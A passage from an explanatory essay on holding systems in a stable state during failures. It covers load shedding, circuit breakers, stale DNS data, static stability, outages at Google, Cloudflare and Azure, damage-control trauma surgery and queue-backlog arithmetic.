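Degradation has drawbacks even when it works. In one test of level 1 across a whole product, time spent in the app fell by 11%, and comments, posts and other interactions fell by 5%. Users also filed more problem reports than usual. Meza and colleagues consider this far better than an overload, which could produce several orders of magnitude more reports.

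The larger danger is that a mode people rarely use may not work when they need it. The savings from a knob drift as engineers change the software around it. In one exercise, level 2 saved between 2% and 8% on four services, so operators need recent measurements as well as the official target. Meta tests knobs on small groups of users and turns on degradation for everyone once a quarter. Netflix creates artificial surges in its live systems, preferably during the on-call engineer's working hours, and stops the test if customers appear to suffer. Yanacek advises engineers who haven't tested a service far beyond its breaking point to assume it will fail in the worst possible way.

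arc42's *Feature degradation* adds that the core of a service must not depend on the parts it sheds. If the shop's product page can't load until the recommendation service answers, switching off recommendations will take down the page. The switches themselves also have to work during an outage. Meta's operators can use a command-line tool that depends on few other systems, and server-side knobs take effect within seconds. Knobs in phone apps take a couple of minutes by an emergency route and about half an hour by push notification. Because the knobs are configuration settings, a team that freezes configuration during an incident should exempt them.

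### Circuit breakers

Sometimes a service has enough capacity, but another service it relies on is slow or broken. Suppose a shop server can work on 50 requests at once, and 10 customers a second try to pay. If the payment provider normally answers in 0.2 seconds, payments occupy about two of the 50 places. If the provider slows to 10 seconds, they need 100. Soon payments waiting for the provider fill every place, and customers can't even open a product page.

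A software circuit breaker prevents this by cutting off calls to the failing service. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and it counts the failures. If too many fail, say half of the last 20, the breaker opens. New calls fail immediately, and the shop can queue the order instead. After a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker reopens for another 30 seconds. This keeps the shop from sending all its traffic to a provider that hasn't recovered. Many designs require several successful calls before closing the breaker, because one success is weak evidence of recovery.

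A breaker can do harm if it covers too much. If the provider has trouble with only one type of card, a single breaker for all payments may block customers whose cards still work. A queued payment may charge the customer twice, because the original call may have gone through even though it timed out. To prevent this, the shop must give each order a unique identifier that lets the provider recognise a repeat.

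### Serving stale data

When a system can't reach a source of information, it can often answer from an old copy. The Domain Name System (DNS) does this on a large scale. It translates names, such as a shop's web address, into the numerical addresses of servers. Resolvers, the machines that look up names for users, keep each answer for its "time to live", a period set by the name's owner. The original DNS standards implied that resolvers had to discard an answer after that period, even if they couldn't get a new one.

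*Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, 2020), an internet standard published as RFC 8767, changed that rule. A resolver must still try to refresh an expired record. If it has no answer after about 1.8 seconds, just under the 2 seconds that many programs wait, it may return the old record and keep trying. It should label the old record as valid for 30 seconds, so that users' machines soon repeat the request but don't flood the resolver. It should also wait at least 30 seconds before trying a failed source again.

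The standard suggests keeping expired records for one to three days. Lawrence and colleagues say that less than a day covers the vast majority of outages, but that a longer limit leaves time to find the right person and fix the fault. Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, has used the method since 2011. The evidence for it is mainly operating experience like this, which Lawrence and colleagues summarise as significant benefit with minimal downside.

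Web caches, which store copies of pages, have a similar option called stale-if-error, but each website sets its own limit. A page marked "max-age=600, stale-if-error=1200" is fresh for 10 minutes. For 20 minutes after that, the cache may still serve it if the website's server returns an error. A shop could allow a day for product photographs and a few minutes for prices.

Old data is dangerous when users most need to know that it has changed. A DNS resolver must accept a report from the owner's server that a name no longer exists, but if that server is unreachable, the resolver can't find out that the owner has withdrawn the name. An attacker who takes over the old numerical address might then trick a certificate authority into issuing a security certificate for the name. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that certificate authorities use resolvers that don't serve stale answers. Owners can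 also set a record's time to live to zero, which forbids resolvers from keeping it.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of data.

| Data | What an old copy can do | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked permissions | Let a dismissed employee or a stolen login back in | Deny access, with a separate emergency route for the engineers making the repair |
| Account balances | Let a customer spend the same money twice | Show the balance with its time, and hold withdrawals |
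| Safety alerts | Make a missing warning look like an all-clear | Say that alerts are unavailable and point to another source |

Users may not realise they are seeing old data. The engineers who developed the DNS standard considered a signal to mark stale answers, but rejected it as too much bother for too little perceived value. That was reasonable for DNS, where an outdated address usually either still works or fails visibly. An outdated price or stock level looks like a current one, so the shop should show when it last updated the figure. Monitoring screens need the same label, because an operator who sees a healthy error rate from 20 minutes ago may decide no hold is needed.

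## Running on the last known good state

A DNS resolver that returns an expired record gives its users old data. Systems can also run on old instructions, meaning the last settings, routes or permissions they received before the source of new ones failed. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, calls a system statically stable if everything it was doing before a dependency failed keeps working without updates. Nobody has to diagnose the failure or do anything to enter this hold, because the machines already have the instructions they need.

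### What a running server already has

Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, called instances. To launch one, the EC2 control plane has to find a physical machine with room for it, set up a network connection and a disk, create credentials, install firewall rules and send the new settings to the rest of the network. The physical machine then keeps a local copy of everything it needs to route the instance's traffic. If the control plane fails, the instance still sends and receives data, although new settings such as firewall rules may not reach its machine until the control plane recovers. The instance can even reboot, according to AWS's *Static stability*. During AWS's outage of October 2025, existing instances kept running while customers had trouble launching new ones.

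### The price of a spare zone

A cloud region consists of several availability zones, which are physically separate and don't share power. AWS's *Zonal services* describes a service that needs six servers and runs in three zones. If each zone has two servers, losing a zone leaves four to do the work of six. An autoscaler can launch two more, but that takes time and relies on the EC2 control plane, and many other customers may be launching replacements at the same time. A statically stable service runs nine servers, three in each zone, which is 50% more than it needs when every zone is working. If a zone fails, the remaining six can handle the load without launching more.

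In general, if a service must survive the loss of one of its N zones, the other N − 1 must be able to carry the full load. Each zone then needs 1/(N − 1) of the required capacity, and the total is N/(N − 1) times the required capacity. For a service that needs six servers, this gives:

| Zones | Servers per zone | Total servers | Extra servers | Normal load on each server | Share of required capacity left if two zones fail |
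|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 100% | 50% | None |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 33% | 75% | 67% |

The savings shrink with each added zone and can reverse, because servers come in whole numbers. With five zones, each would need one and a half servers, rounded up to two, so the service would run ten, two more than with four zones.

More zones also make it more likely that two will be down at once, since two zones form only one pair but four form six. If each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and zones fail independently, the two-zone service is short of capacity for about half a minute a year and the four-zone service for about three minutes. Few services would pay for four extra servers to avoid that. The assumption of independence matters more, since a bad software update could reach every zone. AWS therefore updates EC2's software in different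 zones on different days.

Spare servers help only if traffic moves to them. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, stops using a zone when its servers fail their health checks, but servers with some bugs can return bad answers and still pass. Suppose one of three zones has such a bug and a request passes through two services, each of which picks a zone at random. The probability that the request avoids the bad zone is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If the first service always calls the second within its own zone, the probability is 2/3.

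A cheaper option is to count optional features as spare capacity. If switching off recommendations cuts the shop's work by a third, four servers can handle what normally takes six, and the shop can survive the loss of a zone without buying more. The shop would have to test regularly that switching off recommendations still saves that much work.

### Switches without a controller

Google's network controller, Orion, installs routes in the switches as forwarding tables. If Orion fails, the switches go on using the last tables they received. Orion also leaves the routes alone if it loses contact with too many switches to route around them. Ferguson and colleagues consider this an advantage of central control, because a router with only a local view can't easily tell that many switches have gone silent at once. How many silent switches Orion will route around depends on the network's spare capacity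 and redundancy.

The hold lasted only a few minutes in Google's outage of 2 June 2019, which began at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time when a bug in maintenance software shut down controllers in several locations (Google Cloud, 2019). The links between locations still worked, according to *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024). The weak point was BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. By default, a network that misses three "keep-alive" messages from a neighbour treats the neighbour as failed and withdraws the routes through it. At Google, the software that sends those messages runs separately from the switches, so its failure can remove routes that still work.

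Full service returned only at 4:10 p.m., partly because the controllers' configuration had been lost and engineers had to rebuild it. Google promised to store the configuration at each location and to let the network run longer without its controllers. Liu and colleagues describe a later safeguard, a second set of simple, rarely changing routes that takes over when the BGP routes disappear. In one later incident, a chain of errors that began in a load balancer caused a BGP route to be withdrawn, and the backup routes kept traffic flowing.

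Liu and colleagues reviewed serious outages in Google's data-centre networks from 2018 to 2022 that began with management operations. They judge that backup routes prevented or limited 21% of them, or would have. This is the designers' own retrospective estimate, but it seems reasonable for a measure aimed at one kind of failure. They have never seen the backup routes send traffic in circles, though they can't prove it won't happen.

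*A Decentralized SDN Architecture for the WAN*, by Krentsel, Saran and colleagues at Google, argues that relying on machines outside the network's data plane has made high availability much harder to achieve. It proposes running the control software inside the routers instead of on a distant controller. A router and its control software would then tend to fail together, so there would be less need for a holding state that covers the loss of one without the other.

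A network can also lose its saved state during the hold. In 2018, the number of routes in Google's wide-area network exceeded an outdated limit, and one program stopped sending route data to the next. The second program correctly kept using its saved copy until routine maintenance restarted it and erased the copy. Other programs couldn't distinguish missing data from an empty list, and their response caused severe congestion for low-priority traffic. After a restart, Orion now waits for every application to report its routes before it changes the switches.

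### Constant work

Keeping old state protects a system when updates stop. A flood of updates can be just as dangerous, and tends to come during a failure, when many things change at once. *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (MacCárthaigh, 2023) describes how AWS avoids this danger with constant work, a design in which machines do the same amount of work whether or not anything has changed.

Route 53, AWS's DNS service, directs users away from failed servers. Its DNS servers receive a complete table of health results every few seconds and consult it whenever they answer a query. The messages are always the maximum size, so a machine that could run 10,000 checks but has only 10 to run still sends 10,000 results, of which 9,990 are dummies. A power failure therefore changes the contents of the table but adds no work. If Route 53 instead edited the DNS records each time a server failed a health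 check, a power loss across a whole zone could make tens of thousands of checks fail together and require millions of edits.

AWS configures its network load balancers in a similar way. The machines behind them fetch a complete configuration file every few seconds and load it even if nothing has changed. If a machine misses an update or receives a damaged copy, the next file corrects the problem. A system that sends only changes needs an additional way to detect lost changes and resend them. Ferguson and colleagues make a related complaint about BGP, which sends a stream of changes instead of the full intended state.

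Constant work uses few resources for small tables, but keeping enough servers running for peak demand is expensive. A website that needs 100 servers at its peak may need only half as many at other times, so MacCárthaigh recommends adding and removing servers as demand changes. The design also can't correct errors in the file, so if the program that writes the file makes a mistake, every machine loads the faulty version.

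### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare learned this from a file used by its bot-detection system, which scores each request to help customers block automated traffic. The file lists the features (traits of a request) that the system's machine-learning model considers. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new attacks.

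Cloudflare's review (2025) explains that engineers changed a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, and a query then began to return duplicate rows. The resulting file contained more than 200 features, the limit for Cloudflare's proxies, which pass traffic between visitors and customers' websites. The proxies normally used about 60. The newer version of the proxy software could not handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. A similar failure had occurred at Google Cloud that June, when a policy record with blank fields crashed the software that checks requests.

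The engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so the query sometimes ran on an unchanged part of the database and produced a good file. The network therefore kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and the team at first suspected an attack.

Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28. At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by moving two internal services to an older version of the proxy. They stopped production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent an earlier file to the whole network. Most traffic then recovered, although the last services took until 17:06. Sending the earlier file was a hold rather than a repair, because it didn't correct the query. The hold came three hours after the first errors because people had to work out which file to replace. If the proxies had rejected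 the bad file and kept the previous one, the hold would have begun immediately, without a diagnosis.

The older proxy didn't crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. As in Google's 2018 outage, software treated missing information as a real value. A separate "no score" result would have let customers decide what to do with unscored requests.

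A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to prevent a repeat. It concluded that the proxies should have fallen back on tested default settings and let traffic through even if the bot-detection software failed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the work is complete and that the bot-detection system now follows the company's "fail stale" rule: it keeps the old file if it can't read the new one, and lets traffic through if it has no old file. Cloudflare also releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. It expects the same mistake would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

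That is plausible for the same mistake. But a file that is readable but wrong would pass the first check, and only the staged release could catch it. Stages also delay the updates that defend against new bots, which is why Cloudflare used to send them everywhere at once.

### Old state, fail open or fail closed

| Choice | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old state | A tested copy exists and is still close enough to the truth | Network routes, bot-detection features |
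| Fail open | Losing the control does less harm than losing the service | Bot scoring when no old file exists |
| Fail closed | A wrong approval could do serious or irreversible harm | New logins to a company's internal systems |

Designers who plan to keep old state still have to choose whether the system fails open or closed when there is none. During the November outage, people already logged in through Cloudflare's access service kept their sessions, while most new logins failed, so nobody got in unchecked. In Google's 2019 outage, existing customers of a service called Cloud Endpoints continued on their old configuration. Services created during the outage had no old configuration, so their requests failed unless the customer had switched on a fail-open option.

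Whether a check should fail open or closed can depend on the size of the possible loss. Suppose the shop's fraud check is down. On small orders, the shop earns 12 units from each genuine sale and loses 60 on each fraud, and 1% of orders are fraudulent. Accepting 100 unchecked orders earns 1,188 units and loses 60, so the check should fail open. On laptops, the shop earns 80 units per genuine sale and loses 2,000 per fraud, and 5% of orders are fraudulent. Accepting 100 unchecked orders earns 7,600 units and loses 10,000, so the shop should hold them until the check returns. The fraud rate may also rise if criminals notice that the check is down, so the shop should limit how long it accepts unchecked orders.

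### When the old state lets the system down

A saved state becomes less accurate as servers move, customers change their settings and credentials expire. A system that blocks changes may also block the ones that would repair it. In one Google incident that Liu and colleagues describe, a faulty update left many switches needing a reboot. Orion misclassified their lack of response as a connection problem and stopped changing routes. Engineers couldn't use the normal tools to take the switches out of service and had to find an emergency override. After the 2019 outage, engineers also had to intervene in three regions to release a control plane from a state that protected existing private-network connections from incorrect changes.

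A system can also save a corrupt state as good, as Azure Front Door did in October 2025. The crash that followed stopped the master process, which manages each server's other processes, and reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations took about 4.5 hours. Tiwari and colleagues say that the processes serving traffic can now continue on their old settings if the master crashes. Microsoft also designed a "Food Taster", a separate process on each server that loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the rest of the server never loads the faulty version. Keeping several older versions is also sensible, because the latest one saved as good may contain a fault that hasn't yet appeared.

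Some dependencies on the control plane become visible only when it fails. When Azure's network gateways restarted on 30 September 2026, they spent about 30 minutes trying to get new settings from the overloaded control plane before using the good settings they had stored locally, according to Microsoft. The update system also marked restarted gateways as healthy before they had their routes, then moved on to their backups, and some customers lost both. A shorter time limit on the attempts to get new settings would have restored connections sooner, at the risk of loading old settings during a brief interruption.

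Recovery plans can have the same problem. AWS's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* warns against plans that edit DNS records, create load balancers or set up an emergency administrator account during an outage. Several of AWS's global services have their control planes in one region in Virginia, so a failure there can block a recovery elsewhere. AWS advises customers to create these resources beforehand and keep the emergency account's credentials in a vault.

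Cloudflare found that its own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed, and that many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. It has since built backup access routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. AWS likewise tells customers to rehearse their recovery plans without access to the control plane.

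## Stabilizing first and repairing later in trauma surgery

Trauma surgeons use a hold when they fear that the patient would die during a full repair. Unlike in most of the holds described so far, they often know exactly what is wrong, for instance a torn vein and a bullet hole in the bowel. They stop the bleeding, send the patient to intensive care with other injuries unrepaired, and finish the work a day or two later. Surgeons call this damage control, and they call an operation that repairs everything at once definitive surgery.

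### Why a long operation can kill

Surgeons traditionally repaired every injured organ in one operation. *Efficacy and safety of damage control in experimental animal models of injury* explains why this can fail when the patient is bleeding heavily. The repairs take time, and the patient loses blood throughout. Tissues that receive too little blood produce lactic acid, and the body cools. Replacement fluids without clotting factors dilute the remaining blood, so it clots less well. Cold and acidity weaken clotting further, and the extra bleeding worsens both. Surgeons call the combination of cold, acidity and poor clotting the lethal triad. *Predictive factors of mortality in damage control surgery for abdominal trauma* adds low calcium and calls the result the lethal diamond.

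In 1997, Cosgriff and colleagues studied 58 trauma patients to estimate how strongly these problems are linked. They calculated the risk that a severely injured, heavily transfused patient's blood would take more than twice the normal time to clot. *Evidence for use of damage control surgery and damage control interventions*, a systematic review by Roberts, Bobrovitz and colleagues (2021), gives the results. Normal blood has a pH of about 7.4, and a lower pH means the blood is more acidic.

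| Other problems the patient has | Risk of failed clotting |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Systolic blood pressure below 70 | 39% |
| Temperature below 34 °C | 49% |
| pH below 7.1 | 58% |
| Low blood pressure and low temperature | 85% |
| All three | 98% |

The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the rise from 10% to 98% is hard to dismiss.

A surgeon can also stop too late. Burch and colleagues (1992), in *Abbreviated laparotomy and planned reoperation for critically injured patients*, described 200 patients whose abdominal operations surgeons had cut short. The patients' average temperature was 32.1 °C and their average pH was 7.09. Burch and colleagues derived a rough limit on how fast a patient could need blood and still live for 48 hours:

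units of red cells per hour = 35.7 × pH − 242

Patients can survive less bleeding when their blood is more acidic. The limit is about 15 units an hour at a pH of 7.2 and about 8 at a pH of 7.0.

### From the first operation to the last

In the first operation, the surgeon deals only with bleeding and contamination from torn bowel. *Factors influencing mortality in patients with abdominal trauma undergoing damage control therapy* lists the main ways to stop the bleeding: tying off or stitching blood vessels, bridging a torn vessel with a temporary tube, packing an injured liver and removing a ruptured spleen. The surgeon may also tie off the ends of damaged bowel without rejoining them. Some of these measures, such as removing the spleen, are permanent, so the first operation is partly a repair.

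The surgeon then covers the open abdomen with a vacuum dressing, a plastic sheet or a mesh. Swollen organs may not fit behind a closed abdominal wall, and forcing it shut can raise the pressure inside enough to cut off their blood supply. The pressure can rise dangerously even under a vacuum dressing, so Upstate's hospital protocol, *Damage control surgery*, tells staff to measure it through the bladder catheter when necessary.

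In intensive care, staff warm the patient, give blood and clotting factors, and restore circulation. This takes a lot of blood and equipment. *Outcomes of damage control laparotomy after trauma in low and middle-income countries* puts typical mortality after damage control at 10% to 25% in rich countries, where hospitals have both. In hospitals that lack blood and equipment, surgeons can cut an operation short but may be unable to make the patient fit for the next one.

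Finally, the surgeon reopens the abdomen, removes the packing, looks for missed injuries, rejoins the bowel and closes the abdominal wall if possible. In an early study of damage control from 1993, these second operations took an average of 4.3 hours.

### The first studies

*Management of the major coagulopathy with onset during laparotomy* (Stone, Strom and Mullins, 1983) describes 31 patients whose blood stopped clotting during abdominal surgery. Surgeons treated the first 14 in the usual way, replacing blood and completing every repair, and one survived. With the next 17, they repaired the major blood vessels, closed off the damaged bowel, packed the abdomen with 4 to 17 surgical pads and closed it tightly. Twelve lived long enough for a second operation, 15 to 69 hours later, and 11 survived. The survival rate was 65% in the second group and 7% in the first, but the second group was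 treated later, so general improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

Ten years later, Rotondo, Schwab and colleagues (1993), in *'Damage control'*, reviewed the records of 46 patients with penetrating abdominal wounds who needed more than 10 units of red cells. Surgeons used damage control on 24 and definitive surgery on 22. Overall survival was similar, at 55% in one group and 58% in the other. The published summary assigns the 58% to definitive surgery, but the labels are probably reversed, because 14 of 24 is 58% and 12 of 22 is 55%.

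The famous result covers the 22 patients with an injury to a major blood vessel and at least two injured organs. Ten of 13 survived after damage control (77%), against one of nine after definitive surgery (11%). The results for the other 24 patients are rarely cited alongside it. Subtracting the 22 from the totals shows that about 4 of 11 survived after damage control and 11 of 13 after definitive surgery.

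Damage control may have helped the worst injured and harmed the rest, but surgeons chose the operation for each patient and may have cut it short mainly when the patient was already doing badly. This problem, called confounding by indication, can bias a comparison in either direction. The numbers are also very small. In the subgroup, the odds of survival were 27 times higher with damage control, but Roberts and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 1,297. The records are good evidence that some very badly injured patients can survive with an unfinished operation, but not of how many of them would have died with a finished one.

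### The Houston trial

To remove this bias, researchers have to assign the operation at random. Surgeons at a trauma centre in Houston ran a pilot randomized trial from 2016 to 2019. They expected better outcomes from definitive surgery because, in an earlier comparison of matched patients, 55% of damage-control patients died or had a major abdominal complication, compared with 18% of those who had definitive surgery.

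A research assistant, available day and night, asked the surgeon during each emergency operation whether the patient qualified. If so, the assistant opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to a group. Of 489 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery, only 40 entered the trial, though the researchers had wanted 56. One withdrew, which left 18 in the damage-control group and 21 in the definitive group.

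The trial enrolled so few patients mainly because it accepted only those for whom the surgeons had no clear preference. It excluded patients who needed packing to control bleeding or whose blood pressure stayed low, because the surgeons thought those patients needed damage control. While agreeing on these criteria, the hospital had cut its use of damage control from 39% to 17% of emergency abdominal operations, so the surgeons were unsure about fewer patients. Emergency operations then became less common for a time, a safety review paused the trial for five months, and the funding ended.

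| Outcome | Damage control (18) | Definitive surgery (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0% | 33% |
| Deep abdominal infection | 28% | 38% |
| Abdominal wall came apart after closure | 0% | 20% |
| Surgeons had to reopen a closed abdomen | 11% | 29% |

Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant (p = 0.010). But the definitive group was more badly injured to begin with and had received more blood. Five of its seven deaths followed a switch to comfort care, and the safety board did not think the type of operation had directly caused any of the seven.

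The researchers had planned a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated assumption and updates it with the data. They assumed that neither operation was better on average and that the true risk ratio was 95% likely to lie between 0.5 and 2. In the raw data, the risk of death or a major abdominal complication was 1.71 times as high with definitive surgery. Combining the data with the starting assumption lowered the ratio to 1.22, with an 85% probability that definitive surgery increased the risk. Adjusting for injury severity and earlier transfusions lowered the ratio to 1.06 and the probability to 66%. The starting assumption affects this result about as much as the data from the 39 patients, so 66% is only a mild reason to prefer damage control. The Houston surgeons still decided to use damage control more freely until a larger trial could provide a clearer answer.

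They also asked the survivors about their health, using a scale on which 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as death. Six months after discharge, the median score was 0.50 after damage control and 0.51 after definitive surgery. The researchers estimated a 23% probability that definitive surgery had produced a noticeably better result. Only 25 patients answered, and more of the definitive group had died, so its survivors may have been the fitter ones. It is clearer that both groups were still in poor health.

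Altomare, Spota and colleagues (2025), in *Does damage control surgery for abdominal trauma have a real impact*, found only seven studies to review, the Houston trial and six observational ones. The trial favoured damage control on deaths within 30 days. In the observational studies, the odds of death within 24 hours were higher with damage control (odds ratio 1.49), but the confidence interval of 0.48 to 4.68 allows for a large effect in either direction. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low and concluded that no one has shown damage control to be superior.

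### The harm of stopping too often

A patient with an open abdomen can develop infections, and exposed bowel can break down and leak through the wound, a complication called a fistula. *Early application of abdominal re-approximation anchor system* reports historical rates of 2% to 25% for fistulas and 30% to 40% for multiple organ dysfunction. If the surgeon can't rejoin the abdominal wall, the patient is left with a hernia, in which the bowel bulges under the skin, and may need more surgery months later. In Stone's study, every patient who survived to a second operation after damage control had a wound infection.

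A patient who would otherwise have died may gladly accept these complications, but they are needless for a patient who could have survived a single operation. Restarting a chemical plant after a spurious trip is a similarly needless risk.

This seems to happen fairly often. *Variation in use of damage control laparotomy for trauma by trauma centers* (Roberts, Faris and colleagues, 2021) cites data from 12 American hospitals that used damage control in 33% to 83% of urgent abdominal operations. Mortality didn't differ significantly between the hospitals, but patients who had damage control suffered more complications. *Indications for the Appropriate Use of Damage Control Surgery* (Roberts, Duchesne and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Hatch and colleagues of one large trauma centre between 2004 and 2008. One in five damage-control patients there had none of the traditional reasons for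 it, and only a third were acidotic when they reached intensive care.

Martin and colleagues studied patients who arrived with adequate blood pressure and no severe head injury. After adjustment for differences between the groups, those who had damage control had about three times the odds of a major complication and stayed in hospital almost 10 days longer. Surgeons may still have seen something during the operation that the records don't contain, and adjustment and matching can't fully correct for this. The Houston team's experience is a reason for caution, because its matched records favoured definitive surgery but its later trial tended to favour damage control.

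The Houston hospital cut its use of damage control by agreeing on when to use it and sharing its figures openly. John Harvin, who presented the project, told The Hospitalist that the reduction lasted after the project ended but cautioned that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

Six large American trauma centres then tried for a year to repeat this only by reviewing each case and telling the surgeons the verdict. *Better understanding the utilization of damage control laparotomy* (2019) reports that the rate of damage control didn't fall. Senior surgeons voted on all 209 damage-control cases and judged that definitive surgery would probably have been safe in 47 of them (22%).

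| Reason for damage control | Cases judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Packing to control bleeding | 103 of 115 (90%) |
| Unstable circulation | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Planned second look at the bowel | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The surgeons cast these votes in hindsight, with the full case in front of them. The votes still suggest cutting back first on second looks, which are often a precaution in an otherwise stable patient. MDedge's *It may be time to rethink damage-control laparotomy* reports that, for damage-control patients whose abdomens surgeons could have closed at once, definitive surgery carried about the same risk of major abdominal complications but probably meant less time in hospital and on a ventilator.

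Damage control surgery is still becoming more common outside trauma. Littlefield, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Increased use of damage control laparotomy* that the odds of its use in emergency bowel surgery rose by 7% a year between 2014 and 2020, or about 50% over the period. Mortality stayed the same while septic shock before surgery became more common, so the extra use may have kept sicker patients alive or made no difference.

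### When to start and when to go back

Roberts, Bobrovitz and colleagues, in *Indications for Use of Damage Control Surgery in Civilian Trauma Patients*, collected 1,107 reasons to use damage control from 175 articles and reduced them to 123 distinct indications. Nine experts rated 101 of these appropriate. They gave some of their highest ratings to hypothermia, acidosis and failed clotting, to transfusion of more than 10 units of red cells before the operation, and to certain injuries that are very hard to repair quickly. They were unsure about cutting an operation short only because it had lasted 90 minutes.

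The next table sets the usual thresholds beside Upstate's criteria for returning to surgery and the average values among Rotondo's damage-control survivors.

| Measurement | Start damage control | Return to surgery | Rotondo's survivors, before and after intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 34 °C | Normal | 33.2 °C, then 37.7 °C |
| Clotting time | Over 1.5 times normal | Clotting problem resolved | 19.5 seconds, then 13.3 |
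| Blood pH | Below 7.2 | No separate target | 7.37, then 7.42 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Persistently below 90 | Circulation stable | No average published |

The survivors' average pH was normal from the start, so a patient can need damage control without showing every part of the triad. Many surgeons prefer to choose damage control before all three signs appear. They also watch how the patient's condition changes, and nearly 90% of respondents in one survey agreed that a patient who clearly improves during the operation should have definitive surgery after all.

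Agreement among surgeons doesn't prove that the thresholds are right. The systematic review by Roberts and colleagues found evidence of better outcomes for only 6 of 59 indications, all of it from observational studies. No study had tested whether different surgeons would make the same decision in the same case.

The timing of the return is no better established. Surgeons traditionally go back after 24 to 48 hours, because the patient may bleed again if they go sooner and develop an infection if they wait longer. That advice rests largely on expert opinion and small retrospective studies, according to *Timing of planned reoperation after damage control surgery in patients with trauma*. Upstate's protocol gives 48 to 72 hours. A planned return isn't always better than operating again only when necessary. *Abbreviated emergency laparotomy in the non-trauma setting* describes a trial in which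 232 patients with severe abdominal infections had either a planned second operation or one only if their condition required it. The main outcome didn't differ significantly, although 94% of the first group and 42% of the second had another operation. Trauma surgeons who have left packing in the abdomen don't have this choice, because they must operate again to remove it.

### What engineers can borrow

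The evidence for the exact numbers is weak, but damage control has a structure that many technical holds lack. Surgeons use the patient's measured condition to decide when to begin, most of the measurements have a target, and the team plans the second operation as soon as it ends the first. ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance had no operating limits for its standby mode, and Waymo's cars had no time limit for waiting at dark traffic lights. The online shop could follow the surgeons' approach. It could start a hold when 5% of checkouts fail, aim for an error rate below 0.5% and a queue of fewer than 100 orders, and set a time to decide on the repair even if it hasn't met those targets.

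The shop would have to find its own numbers, because a healthy body temperature is much the same in everyone, but a queue that is normal for one service may be disastrous for another. Patients also recover during the hold, because warmth and transfusions help the body restore its own balance. A server may work through a backlog in that time, but the hold won't fix a bug in its software. However, engineers can replace a broken server with a copy and keep the original for study, so they less often need a damaged system to survive its repair.

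Engineers could also have much better evidence than surgeons do. The Houston team needed almost three years and special ethical approval to randomise 40 patients. A company can switch off a feature for a random sample of users in an afternoon, as Meta does, and measure how much losing it hurts them.

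## How long a hold can last

Surgeons who leave packing in a patient's abdomen have to operate again within a few days, partly because the risk of infection grows while they wait. Every hold uses something up, even if the system looks stable. Three things limit how long a hold can last: stores that run down, permissions that expire and work that piles up.

### What runs out

A hold that uses up fuel, battery charge or spare capacity can last only as long as the supply does. Several robotaxis ran out of charge during San Francisco's July gridlock. If the rate of use is steady, the time left is the supply above any reserve divided by that rate. Suppose a company freezes the program that replaces broken servers. If it has 100 servers, needs 90 and loses one every six hours, it will have no spares left after 60 hours.

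A server may depend on permissions that work normally until they expire, such as a lease (a time-limited right to use a resource), a cached DNS record, a security certificate or a login credential. It can't renew any of these while the service that issues them is down, as happened with AWS's leases in October 2025. Suppose credentials last an hour and each server renews its own every 30 minutes. When renewal stops, the credentials have between 30 minutes and an hour left, so the service runs normally for half an hour, then steadily loses servers until none are left.

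Work piles up when a hold postpones it, as with the shop's unpaid orders or the changes waiting behind a freeze. The system may get through the hold without trouble and then need far longer than the hold itself to catch up.

### The backlog after a pause

Suppose requests arrive at a rate a, and a service that can process them at a rate c stops for a time T. If every request waits in a queue, the queue holds aT requests when processing resumes. New requests keep arriving and use up a of the capacity, which leaves c − a for the queue. The time needed to clear it is therefore

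aT / (c − a).

If 800 requests arrive each second and the service can handle 1,000, a one-hour hold leaves 2.88 million requests in the queue. New requests keep arriving after the hold, so the service can clear the queue at only 200 a second and takes four hours to catch up.

| Capacity in normal use | Queue after a one-hour hold | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 million | 1 hour |
| 80% | 2.88 million | 4 hours |
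| 95% | 3.42 million | 19 hours |

The queue at 95% is less than twice as long as at 50%, but it takes 19 times as long to clear because the service has only a tenth of the spare capacity. Adding servers increases that spare capacity. In the 80% case, going from 1,000 to 1,800 requests a second cuts the recovery from four hours to 48 minutes. Processing some requests during the hold also shortens the recovery. If the service handles 600 a second, the queue grows by only 200 a second and clears in an hour.

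If the service drops requests instead of queueing them, it has no backlog to clear and can answer new requests promptly once it restarts. But 2.88 million requests fail, and some of the people who sent them will try again. Queueing makes sense for an order, which is still worth processing an hour later, but not for a page that the customer has stopped waiting for. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns against long backlogs for this reason. As a compromise, the service can discard requests once they are ten minutes old. The queue then holds 480,000 requests at the restart and clears in 40 minutes.

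The formula can also set a hold's time limit in advance. A service that must catch up within an hour of restarting can pause for an hour if its load is 50% of capacity, 15 minutes at 80%, and just over three minutes at 95%.

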